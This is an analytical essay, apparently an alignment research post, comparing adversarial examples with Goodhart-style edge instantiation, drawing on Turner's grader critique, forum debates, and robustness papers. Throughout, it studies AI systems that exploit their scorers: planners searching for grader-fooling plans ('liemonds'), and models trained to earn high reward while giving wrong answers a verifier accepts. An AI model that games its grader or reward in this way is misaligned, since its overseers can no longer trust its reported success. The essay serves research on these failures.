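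Maxwell proposed a different test that directly targets Goodhart's law. A program receives some labelled data from an unknown function, which stands in for what people want, and has to guess which input gives the highest value. The program's penalty is its regret, which is the function's true maximum minus the value at the guess. Most inputs have negative values, just as most things a powerful AI system could do would be bad. The program may also decline to guess and score 0. If the true maximum is 10, a guess worth 7 has a regret of 3, declining has a regret of 10, and a guess worth −50 has a regret of 60, so a program that is unsure does better to decline.

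The program could avoid risk by repeating the best input in its data. The organisers can prevent this by restricting it to a feasible region that contains few or no labelled inputs. Maxwell compares this restriction to the position of an agent that can't choose its circumstances, only what to do in them. The organisers can also corrupt some labels to represent people's mistakes about their own values. Maxwell wanted programs to bring the chance of a harmful guess well below 0.1%.

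The classic adversarial example then looks like an odd special case, in which the feasible region has shrunk to two points and someone who has inspected the program's model has picked both to deceive it. Maxwell thinks real situations are rarely this adversarial. He even suspects that more options make Goodhart's law easier to overcome, because a larger set is more likely to include something already known to be good.

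The weak point in this argument is the assumption that only an adversary picks out deceptive options. Under Goodhart's curse, a program picks them out itself by choosing the option it rates highest. Maxwell's benchmark would measure this effect, which is a point in its favour, but the effect is closer to adversarial examples than he allows in his essay. He also concedes that a real agent often can't fall back on a known good action, since the best action in one set of circumstances may not be the best in another.

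### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Maxwell treats Goodhart's law as a single phenomenon, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four variants. This lets us ask more precisely where adversarial examples and edge instantiation each belong. The paper builds on Garrabrant's earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

| Variant | How the proxy fails | Example |
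|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for the error in the score | Height helps, but the best player is 6 ft 3 in, and a random 7-footer would probably be worse |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur where the usual relation between proxy and goal breaks down | The tallest man on record, at 8 ft 11 in, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal | A person takes up basketball in order to grow taller |
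| Adversarial | An agent with a different goal exploits the use of the proxy | Hopeful players lie about their height |

Manheim and Garrabrant further divide the extremal variant into two cases. In what they call model insufficiency, the learned relation between proxy and goal is accurate only near the data. In a change of regime, the relation was correct for the cases observed, but a different one holds at the extreme.

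Edge instantiation is mainly an extremal Goodhart failure. The flooded room is a change of regime. The designers want more water up to four buckets, and water beyond that does damage, even though the count remains accurate. A trained smile recogniser that accepts molecular faces is a case of model insufficiency. Neither case needs an adversary, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that extremal failures can happen without one.

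The adversarial variant requires a second agent with a goal of its own. A spammer qualifies, because the spammer wants to deliver advertisements and the filter's owner wants to stop them. A planner that maximises the goal its designers gave it is harder to classify. Manheim and Garrabrant count the cobra effect as adversarial. It is named after a story, possibly untrue, in which the authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. An agent trained on reward looks rather like a cobra breeder, except that the breeders had aims of their own before the reward was offered. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula, the agent also starts with a goal, and the reward is added to it. If the planner started with no goal, there is no second goal, and the failure is an ordinary extremal one.

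This puts adversarial examples and edge instantiation in separate categories, but the categories overlap, because Manheim and Garrabrant's adversary always works through one of the other variants. A spammer who misspells the words that a filter looks for changes the score without changing the message, which is the causal variant. An attacker who finds a pattern of pixels unlike anything in the training data is exploiting model insufficiency, just as the planner with the smile recogniser does. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* tentatively objects that the taxonomy defines the adversarial variant in terms of agents and the regressional and extremal ones in terms of statistics. The objection seems right for this purpose, because "adversarial" describes who chose the input and why, but not why the scorer got it wrong.

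### Where the two overlap

Neither class contains the other. A flood that maximises a correct count of water is edge instantiation, but it involves no misclassification. No maximiser would choose a sticker that makes a full cauldron look empty, because it lowers the score, yet the sticker is an adversarial example. Both counterexamples are quite narrow, since the first requires a scorer that measures its quantity perfectly and the second requires an error that lowers the score.

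A small change to the cauldron story removes the first of these conditions. Suppose the designers train a network to predict how they would rate a scene, instead of counting buckets, and all the training pictures show cauldrons in dry rooms. The network may learn that more water is better and give a flooded room its highest rating. The designers would have rated that room very badly, so the network's prediction is wrong. If the definition of an adversarial example doesn't require intent, the flood is then both an adversarial example and an edge instantiation. The same is true whenever a search ends at something that a learned model of people's judgement overrates.

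## The case that it depends on how the agent chooses its plans

Adversarial examples and edge instantiation overlap only if an agent searches for the plan its scorer rates highest. In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing partly with Garrett Baker, argued that designers don't have to build such agents. He also argued that many proposals for safe AI look hopeless only because they assume this kind of agent.

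He mainly criticizes a design with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. Suppose the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce, and training makes the actor seek only high grades. The actor then pursues diamonds only as a way to get those grades. If some peculiar plan would make the grader predict an enormous number of diamonds, the actor prefers that plan to opening a mine. Successful training has therefore made the actor search for adversarial inputs to the grader.

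### The two children

Turner explains the alternative with a story about a mother whose son keeps getting into trouble at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, which produces what Turner calls the value-child, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, which produces the evaluation-child.

The evaluation-child plans his day by consulting a mental model of his mother. The model rates each plan for hard work and for good behaviour, and he picks the plan with the highest total. At first he acts just like the value-child. Then his model begins to reflect his mother's crush on the gym teacher, which slightly inflates the rating of any plan that keeps him near the gym. He works a little less and spends more time there. Once he is far more intelligent, he finds that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted at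 63 degrees, the model gives a rating of 10 million, compared with the 8 or 9 that a good day used to get.

An equally intelligent value-child has no reason to look for the scribbles, or to draw them if he finds them, because drawing them isn't hard work. The mother doesn't have to see the blackboard in either case. The evaluation-child wants a plan that his model of her rates highly, so the problem arises even if the grader is only a formula inside the agent, and it is separate from the problem of tampering with a real grader.

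Turner accepts that an agent can use an evaluator to make choices. If he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he has used an evaluator. He would be optimising for its output only if his one goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun. His objection also doesn't cover using a grader in training. Developers who reward an agent whenever it touches a diamond are using a grader to shape the agent, but the resulting agent need not aim for high grades.

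Turner expects simple goals to be no easier to grade safely than human values, which implies that the complexity of human values is not the source of the difficulty. He argues that a superintelligent actor with a large enough choice of real-world plans would exploit a grader for planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe as surely as a grader for human values. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent than the actor. He allows that a grader can be safe if it gives 1 to a single exact plan and 0 to everything else, but its designers would already have to know that plan.

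This argument helps much more with adversarial examples than with edge instantiation. An agent that values diamonds has no use for a plan that merely fools a grader, but it may still want far more diamonds than anybody intended. Turner imagines two people, one fanatical about pink diamonds and the other about white ones, and expects superintelligent versions of both to make diamonds. Nothing in the example stops them from using up everything else in the process. Similarly, an agent that values a full cauldron for its own sake might still flood the workplace, since the flood involves no mistake about how full the cauldron is. Turner agrees that a superintelligent agent's values matter and could make things go wrong. So if his distinction holds, it is a reason to treat the two phenomena separately, because changing the agent's motive removes its reason to look for the scorer's mistakes but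 not its reason to go to extremes.

### Whether the motive changes the arithmetic

Goodhart's curse affects anyone who picks the highest-rated of several plans, whatever their motive. With three equally good plans and normally distributed errors, the top-rated one is overrated by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, compared with nearly 5 for a million plans. A value-child who rated a million plans and chose the highest-rated one would be misled as badly as an evaluation-child with the same plans and ratings.

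Turner accepts that the effect comes in degrees. If he is choosing among three research directions and is grumpy while considering one of them, he may pass over the best, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal. The value-child's protection must therefore come from how he comes up with plans and how few he compares.

In Turner's account of the value-child's first day back at school, the child compares hardly any plans. His friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that he will still be distracted by it in maths. He works out that the conversation is the cause and decides to get away, so he asks a classmate about problem 3 of the homework and starts walking. The plan comes from his explanation of a threat to something he cares about, not from a search through possible plans for one he would rate highly.

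A correspondent called tailcalled pointed out that the same kind of thinking could go badly wrong. The value-child might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that the child could make this mistake, and that he would be overrating a plan. But he replied that the child had not gone looking for an overrated plan, and that intelligent people generally try to avoid being fooled in this way. That seems right, but the surgery would still kill the child. Turner has a good case that an agent that reasons from causes will run into fewer bad errors than one that searches for them. He doesn't estimate how many fewer, and the agent presumably runs into more of them as it considers stranger plans.

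Turner also describes how the search could return. Suppose an agent has several competing values, and the part of it that wants luxuries proposes buying a golden laptop, stressing that the purchase will stimulate the economy and so help people. That part has shaped the plan to appeal to the agent's altruism, much as an attacker shapes an input. Turner compares this to motivated reasoning in people and thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent would get rid of it by settling the conflict among its values.

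### Diamonds and liemonds

Two commenters on an alignment forum debated the same question at length, using a more specific picture of the agent. Another user, DragonGod, had asked why a powerful system should have to be safe against an adversary when there may be no one attacking it. One of the two commenters, here called the pessimist, answered that the agent's planner is the adversary.

The pessimist described an agent built from three trained networks. An action network suggests promising actions, a world model predicts their results, and a value network rates those results. The agent combines them using Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. It builds a tree of possible action sequences, mostly explores the branches that look promising, and follows the sequence whose outcome is rated highest. If the value network gives some bad outcome an abnormally high rating,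 the rest of the agent is already set up to search for it.

The optimist replied that a planner is a tool that the rest of the agent uses. People build on methods that have worked and avoid methods that tend to fool them, such as paying somebody to write the most convincing plan possible. They don't evaluate every possible plan against their values and carry out whichever scores highest.

The pessimist introduced "liemonds", objects that the value network wrongly counts as diamonds. An agent can make them so easily that they offer a score many times higher than any number of diamonds could. The optimist accepted that the agent would take a liemond if it came across one, but saw no reason for it to make them. Liemonds and diamonds come from different processes, so trying to make diamonds doesn't produce liemonds by accident. Training rewarded the agent for diamonds, never for finding a loophole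 in its own concept of them, and so strengthened habits such as studying geology or visiting jewellers. When the agent calls its planner, it passes on a goal such as "get diamonds" rather than a request for the highest possible output from its value network.

The pessimist thought that any agent clever enough to be useful would think of liemonds. Somebody who values saving lives may decide that a person uploaded to a pleasant computer simulation is still alive, and so set out to freeze people's heads for later uploading. The plan is a bizarre loophole by the standards of the evolutionary process that gave people this value, since uploaded people have no genes. Yet people think of it, and some endorse it. The pessimist also doubted that training would discourage such ideas. Suppose the agent comes across an error in the value network about once every 100 training steps, and human labels take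 50 steps to correct it. The correction changes the value network but not the habit of trying strange things, which the high ratings strengthened in the meantime. The optimist answered that training constantly strengthens the habit of making diamonds, so the habit of trying strange things would steadily lose influence.

The upload example is the pessimist's best argument because it involves no search over a value network. A person starts from a concept they already have and reasons their way to a case unlike those that shaped it. But it is less clear that the person has made a mistake, and the pessimist needs a case in which the agent pursues something its designers would call an error.

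By the end, the two agreed about particular designs. The optimist accepted that an agent which runs tree search and takes the action with the best value is optimising for its value function. They still disagreed about which designs would produce capable agents. The optimist expected agents that try to consider every plan to be outcompeted because they waste so much computation. The pessimist expected little from policy-gradient training, which makes actions more likely when they led to high reward. This training is noisy and does not show which actions deserved the credit. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 are evidence for the optimist's view, since developers train them largely with policy-gradient methods, although only after training them to imitate a great deal of text.

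### The most face-like face

A similar point arose in a dispute about generated pictures. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because if designers leave a single component such as boredom out of an agent's goal, the agent might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk is short for existential risk), replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet systems that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. She shows eight generated faces, which she did not cherry-pick, and they all look ordinary, though she admits she once saw one made of neon green goo. She argues that a person who leaves out boredom when writing down human values from memory is making the same kind of mistake as a child who leaves out the nose when drawing a face from memory.

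Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, was not persuaded. He asked people to wake him "when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". An agent that wants a good future will look for the best one it can get, so the fair comparison is with the image that scores highest as a face.

Several people objected that nobody generates faces by that method. A generator such as StyleGAN2-ADA turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Each number is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros, which produces an ordinary face. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, don't maximise a face score either, and more computing power makes their faces more realistic. To get a monstrous image, someone has to take a network that recognises faces and adjust an image's pixels to maximise the network's score.

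Ege Erdil, who had criticised Grace's essay in a published conversation with Ronny Fernandez, answered that people avoid this technique because they know it fails, and that its failure was his point. A model can be reliable on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs chosen by a powerful optimiser. Generators avoid the problem by staying close to their training data. An agent that stayed equally close to what people do could work faster than people, but it would only have ideas that people would have, and it would repeat their mistakes.

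Another commenter made the point with essays. The most probable essay under a language model is bad, and may be just one word repeated. A person who wants an excellent essay needs a measure of quality that stays accurate when something is optimising hard for a high score.

The defenders of the face analogy suggested planning in the way that diffusion models draw. The agent would sample from realistic plans, giving more weight to those that its scorer expects to succeed:

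probability of choosing a plan ∝ how often the generator produces it × the scorer's probability that it succeeds.

Suppose good plans make up 1% of what the generator produces, and the scorer gives them a 90% chance of success. Plans that fool the scorer make up one in a billion, and it gives them 100%. All other plans get zero. An agent that maximises the scorer's rating always picks a plan that fools it. An agent that samples plans in proportion to their frequency times their rating picks one about once in nine million choices, because the higher rating barely offsets the rarity.

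The protection depends on the score having a ceiling. In the liemonds exchange, the pessimist proposed an agent that samples possible futures in proportion to e^(U/T), where U is the score and T is a small constant. Even with T as large as 1, a future that scores 100 gets e^90, or about 10^39, times the weight of one that scores 10. The higher-scoring futures could not realistically be rare enough to offset that. The optimist first objected that no real agent could sample this way, because it would have to score every possible future beforehand, but later conceded that such an agent's scorer would have to withstand attack.

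Sampling also leaves a different danger, which its defenders acknowledged. If the scorer can't tell good plans from bad ones, the agent may produce a realistic plan with a terrible result, just as an image model asked for a happy person might produce a lifelike picture of a corpse. Critics also thought that sampling gains safety by giving up quality. One predicted that if developers trained a diffusion model on every kind of picture except faces, then used a classifier to steer it towards faces, the results would be nightmarish. The critic believed that most good futures would be just as unfamiliar to a planner trained on the present. The defenders replied that a planner could learn from its own imagined plans and gradually reach new ones, provided developers kept improving the scorer alongside it. But the scorer would then need to be reliable on unfamiliar plans, and sampling was supposed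 to reduce that need.

Erdil and Fernandez found another weakness in the analogy. People can judge almost perfectly whether a picture shows a face, but they are poor judges of whether a plan will make the world better, and an AI system can learn to propose plans that only look good. Fernandez accepted this objection, although he had thought highly of Grace's argument. He still said he would be fairly happy with a system that went wrong once in a million decisions. Erdil disagreed, because many systems will make many decisions. At that rate, the chance of at least one error in a million independent decisions is 63%. With faces, an error does no harm and developers can fix the generator afterwards.

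Grace has good evidence that a network can learn a complicated concept without leaving out the obvious parts. That weakens the old argument that values are too complex to learn from examples. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when an agent searches for the highest score, because it comes from generators, which never run that search.

### Three places where the search can happen

A search for whatever a scorer rates highly can happen in training, in selection among a finished system's outputs, or in the system's own planning. Much of the disagreement about planners comes from people treating evidence about one kind of search as evidence about another.

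In training, a scorer rates what the system does, and an optimiser changes the system's weights to make highly rated behaviour more likely. The system doesn't need to want high ratings or to contain any model of the scorer. Training of this kind is routine in 2025 and 2026, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that main systems trained this way may learn to exploit their helpers. The models that Tiwari and colleagues trained earned high rewards while getting nearly every problem wrong, and the optimiser could have produced that result without any model having a goal about its score.

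Turner's argument does not cover this search, since it concerns the motives of an agent that has already been trained. But if developers produce the value-child by rewarding behaviour that a flawed scorer rates highly, the scorer's errors can shape what he values. The optimist about liemonds assumed that the agent had never encountered the loophole in training, so the scorer's error about it could not have strengthened any habit. That assumption is reasonable only if the loophole is rare. Egashira and colleagues trained language models on arithmetic using a verifier that accepted near misses. The models soon produced wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and training reinforced them.

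Selection among samples happens after training, when someone generates a number of answers, scores them and keeps the best. Agrawal and colleagues analysed one such setting in 2026. The generator limits what this search can find. The optimist was willing to bet that if someone drew 10,000 pictures from a face generator and kept the five that a face classifier scored highest, all five would still be faces. The pessimist replied by measuring the search in bits, where each bit doubles the number of samples, so 10,000 samples amount to about 13 bits. If pictures that fool the classifier turn up once in 2^40 samples (about a trillion), then 10,000 samples have about one chance in 100 million of including one. The limit is reassuring only if developers know roughly how rare the errors are, which is one reason researchers measure overoptimisation directly. Quantilizers, which pick at random from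 the better-scoring part of a set of ordinary actions, rely on the same limit.

Turner's distinction applies to the agent's own planning. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo search a tree of future positions using a network that rates them, so the pessimist is right about them. The language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 usually have no such component. They write out their reasoning, sometimes compare a few plans, and act, which is closer to Turner choosing among five ways to spend a day with his brother than to a search over every possible plan. Developers can add a search by branching the model's reasoning and keeping the branches that a process reward model prefers. The combined system resembles the pessimist's agent, although the language model still limits which branches the system considers.

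An agent could also come to resemble the evaluation-child without any tree search. If its training rewarded whatever graders liked, it may have learned to reason in words about what a grader will accept. The pessimist had said that language models had no planner of their own, so they needed to resist adversarial inputs only because members of the public might supply them. That was reasonable for a model trained to predict text, but it is a weaker reassurance about models trained by reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks. Such a model may care about the task, the grade or some mixture of the two, and we can't tell which from the absence of a tree search.

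## Whether small perturbations and distant extremes come from the same errors

A search can only find errors that its scorer makes, however the agent generates its plans. An invisibly altered photograph of a dog lies very close to a scorer's training data, while a universe of tiny smiling faces lies very far from it. If the same flaw causes the errors in both cases, training that removes the nearby errors should also improve what a search finds far away. If the flaws are separate, engineers could make a classifier immune to invisible alterations without changing its distant errors.

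### Patterns that people don't see

The linear account of adversarial examples explains how thousands of tiny changes add up, but not why training gives weight to details that people ignore. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that training gives them weight because they do predict the label.

In their terms, a feature is any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

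the average of y × f(x) is above zero.

A feature is robustly useful if its average correlation with the label stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Suppose a faint texture averages +0.5 in pictures of cats and −0.5 in pictures of dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 1 without anyone noticing. The texture helps to classify ordinary pictures, but the attacker can make a typical cat picture score like a dog picture, and vice versa. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours tails and ears over the texture only if they predict the label better.

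To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took the training pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. For each picture, they chose a class at random and made an imperceptible change that caused a standard classifier to assign the picture to that class. They relabelled the picture to match, so a picture that plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original pictures.

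A harsher version of the experiment moved every picture of a given class to the same wrong class, so that all the dogs, for example, were labelled "cats". A classifier that relied on what people can see would get nearly everything wrong. The new classifier still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something true about cats from changes that nobody can see. This also helps explain why one network's adversarial examples often fool another, since networks trained separately on similar data are likely to learn the same features.

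Ilyas and colleagues did not study distant extremes, but their account extends naturally to them. A feature that predicts "cat" in photographs keeps the same weight in the network when the input is not a photograph. An attacker limited to small perturbations can raise the feature a little, while a search over all possible images can raise it as far as it will go. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful things, such as a cat's whiskers. A search that pushed such a feature to its limit might produce whiskers without a cat, much as a search for smiles might produce smiles without people.

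Some adversarial examples have a different source, as Ilyas and colleagues allowed. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated those that use real features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a quirk of one network. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how far each alteration moved the copies' average output. On their scale, 0 is no movement and 1 is the difference in output between ordinary pictures of the two classes. Among successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network, the share that scored below 0.1 fell steeply as the attacker was allowed to make larger alterations.

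| Largest change to any pixel value | Successful attacks that barely moved the other copies |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

The bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues built adversarial examples that did not transfer to the other copies, small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the original label about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label about 95% of the time. This gives some support to the view that nearby and distant errors share a cause, because quirks of a single network have little to do with distant extremes and dominate only when the attacker can barely change the image. But even a budget of 8/255 is tiny compared with the range of options open to a planner, so the trend is suggestive at most.

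If non-robust features were purely a property of the data, engineers could filter them out. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and found much less protection. Under attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255, their classifier was 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Most of the successful attacks still used predictive features, apparently because the network had built new fragile features out of the robust ones.

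### Everything a network takes for a cat

Nearby and distant errors would have a single source if networks accepted far too many inputs as "cat". Salvatore and colleagues set out to measure how large the accepted set is. They call it the network's perceptual manifold and define it as

all pictures x for which p(cat | x) > 0.9,

where p is the probability that the network assigns and every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Nobody can list such a set, so they sampled it. They started from a picture of pure random noise and followed the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", returning any pixel that left its permitted range to the nearest limit. They stopped as soon as the probability passed 0.9, then began again from new noise, for up to a million samples.

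They then estimated the dimension of the set, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its members vary. A sheet of paper in a room is a two-dimensional set in a three-dimensional space. Their main measure, the participation ratio, takes the variance λ of the samples along each principal direction and computes

(sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²).

If the variance is equal in three directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is 3. If the variance is 9 in one direction, 1 in another and zero in the rest, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one line. A second estimate, used as a check, is based on the distances between neighbouring samples and gives only a lower bound in high dimensions. It also showed a large gap, with at least 500 for a standard network and about 20 for natural pictures.

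A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The participation ratios were as follows.

| Network | Dimensions available | Accepted set | Natural pictures of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard classifier of larger photographs (ImageNet) | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
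| CLIP, at full picture size | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP is a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. Salvatore and colleagues required a match score of 0.6, about twice what a real picture of a cat gets for a simple caption, and the accepted pictures still looked like noise. Forced choice doesn't explain this result, because CLIP, unlike a classifier with ten classes, doesn't have to assign noise to any category. The set of accepted pictures was as large for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

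Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept exponentially many pictures that no person would. To show why this should make networks easy to fool, they worked out a simplified case in which the accepted set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

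(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is a kind of average radius of the ellipsoid. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when the difference is squared. In each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, a picture has to cross the whole gap, which accounts for the first term. In the other d directions it only has to reach the ellipsoid's surface, which accounts for the second. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is about 509, almost as far as the 512 between two random pictures. With d = 3,060 it is 2, and whatever remains depends on R.

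Salvatore and colleagues put the squared distance at about 50 for an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions. This is far smaller than 500 but still much more than the classic attacker is allowed, since moving every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3. The formula explains why the set gets closer as the dimension increases, but it doesn't predict how close the set comes in a real network.

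The 18 networks measured came from a public leaderboard and ranged from no robustness at all to more than 70% accuracy under attack. The more robust networks had accepted sets of lower dimension, although nobody had trained them for this. The squared distance from random noise to the accepted set was about 600 for the sets of lowest dimension and fell towards zero for those of highest dimension. Distances from natural pictures of other classes were slightly shorter and closely tracked the distances from noise.

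This last check connects the nearby errors to the distant ones. If the cat set passes close to almost every point in the space, then it passes close to a photograph of a dog, and a small change that moves the photograph into the set produces an adversarial example. The set also passes close to any patch of noise, and a small change there produces an image that the model confidently classifies as "cat" but in which a person could recognise nothing. Shrinking the set would remove errors of both kinds.

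The two confirmed predictions are partly the same result, so the evidence is a little weaker than they suggest. Sampling stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9, so a sample that starts near the set ends as almost the same noise it began as, and pure noise varies in all 3,072 directions. A short distance therefore tends to produce a high measured dimension by itself. It is still striking that a standard network has confident "cats" close to practically any starting point. The link with robustness is a correlation, and nobody has yet shown that reducing the dimension directly makes a network robust.

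Salvatore and colleagues did not test a planner or a reward model. Their result also concerns the set of all inputs that score above a threshold, whereas edge instantiation concerns the highest-scoring input. Such a set can be huge without containing any mistakes. For example, a cauldron can be full in countless different states of the world, some with a wet floor and some with a dry one, and a correct measure of fullness should accept all of them.

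### Errors of sensitivity and errors of invariance

In the flooded workplace, the score stays the same when something important changes, which is usually called an error of invariance. Most research on adversarial examples studies the reverse, errors of sensitivity, where the score changes although nothing important has. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) separated these two failures.

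| | What people care about stays the same | What people care about changes |
|---|---|---|
| Score changes | Sensitivity error: an invisible pattern turns "dog" into "cat" | Correct |
| Score stays the same | Correct | Invariance error: someone poisons a burrito and it still counts as a burrito |

Jacobsen and colleagues showed how much of a picture a classifier can ignore. They built a classifier that loses no information, so running it backwards from its last layer recovers the exact picture. When it sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, only 1,000 of the numbers in that layer decide the class. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. An attack on a conventional network exposed the same weakness.

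They blame the standard training objective. Once a few features predict the label well, the objective does not require the network to use everything else that matters to the class.

Russell's observation about omitted variables describes the same gap. If an objective leaves out a variable people care about, it makes an invariance error whenever that variable gets worse. The goal of filling the cauldron leaves out the state of the floor. A smile recogniser that accepts molecular faces doesn't account for the size of the face or whether it belongs to a person.

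The burrito example comes from *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, the wiki where Yudkowsky described edge instantiation. The designers show an AI system five burritos and five other things, then ask it to make a burrito. The simplest rule that separates the two groups doesn't involve poison, because none of the examples was poisonous, so a burrito full of botulinum toxin fits the rule. The designers could add a burrito with botulinum to the counterexamples, but the system might still accept one with ricin, and if they added that too, one with radioactive iodine.

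The article also points out that two burritos can produce identical images although only one is poisonous. This is a more serious problem than the classic attack, because a better classifier could recognise the dog in an adversarial picture of a dog, but no image classifier can detect a poison that leaves the image unchanged. Detecting it requires a scorer that takes in other information, such as the ingredients.

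A search also reaches the two kinds of error in different ways. The classic attacker follows the gradient of the score, so it changes the variables that the score is sensitive to. If the score ignores a variable, the gradient along it is zero, and the score itself gives the search no reason to change it. Something else has to move that variable, such as a shared budget that makes a safe burrito more expensive than a dangerous one. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, adds that Russell's claim is most plausible when the agent drives the variables in its objective to unusual values, and less obviously true when it only has to set them to ordinary ones.

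The classic perturbation is a sensitivity error, and the best-known cases of edge instantiation are mostly invariance errors. This seems to be good evidence for separate causes, but Jacobsen and colleagues give a reason for caution. If a change can be any size, every misclassified input fits both descriptions. The altered photograph of the dog is a sensitivity error compared with the original, because it gets a new label without new content, and an invariance error compared with a real photograph of a cat, because it has different content and the same label. Similarly, a poisoned burrito is a sensitivity error compared with an empty plate, because both are useless as food but a burrito detector gives them very different scores.

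The two descriptions differ only once we choose a starting point, and the natural choice is the nearest ordinary case. A pinch of toxin makes an ordinary burrito dangerous without changing its score, while a faint pattern turns an ordinary image of a dog into an adversarial example and changes the score a great deal. The choice of starting point matters in practice because engineers train a network on changes to ordinary cases and have to decide which changes should leave its output the same.

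### How curing one error can cause the other

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that making a network less sensitive to small changes can make it too invariant, so that it ignores changes that matter to people. For a given picture, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that would make people give it a different label. Engineers train the network to keep its label under every change of size up to ε. If ε is larger than ε*, they are training it to keep the old label on some pictures that people would label differently. If ε is smaller than ε*, changes larger than ε may still fool the network without affecting how people label the picture.

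A better measure of distance would solve this, since the usual ones are poor. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the picture by the same Euclidean distance as adding random noise that nobody notices. They prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with people's labels is as hard as the classification task itself. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled one.

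They tested the trade-off on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Given an 8, for instance, their program searched for the most similar 3, allowing small shifts and rotations, and copied over just enough of the difference to make the 8 look like a 3. They showed the results to 40 people and counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new digit. With a limit on how many pixels could change, 55 of 100 attempts succeeded, typically with about 25 of the 784 pixels changed.

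On these 55 digits, an undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, while the five defended networks agreed 27% to 58% of the time. When the program could instead change every pixel by up to 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the successful digits. A network adversarially trained against changes of that size agreed on none of them. Among networks trained against changes of different sizes, those that could withstand larger changes agreed with people less often.

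They also examined a network that was proven to keep the correct label for 87% of the test digits under any change that moved no pixel by more than 0.4. The proof was valid, but changes within this limit could make that label wrong. On 100 digits that the program had altered within the limit, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only about 60% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

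Choosing a smaller ε did not solve the problem in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments. Even networks trained against changes smaller than 0.1 were more vulnerable to these attacks than the undefended network. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data helped, but networks trained against large changes were still more vulnerable than the undefended one. The experiments cover only simple digits because networks for other vision tasks were not yet robust enough to show the problem. The argument about distances applies more widely, but nobody knows how large the effect would be for a reward model or a planner's goal.

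In the burrito example, training that keeps the score steady around known good burritos will also keep it steady when someone adds a pinch of toxin, unless the training treats the toxin as a change that matters.

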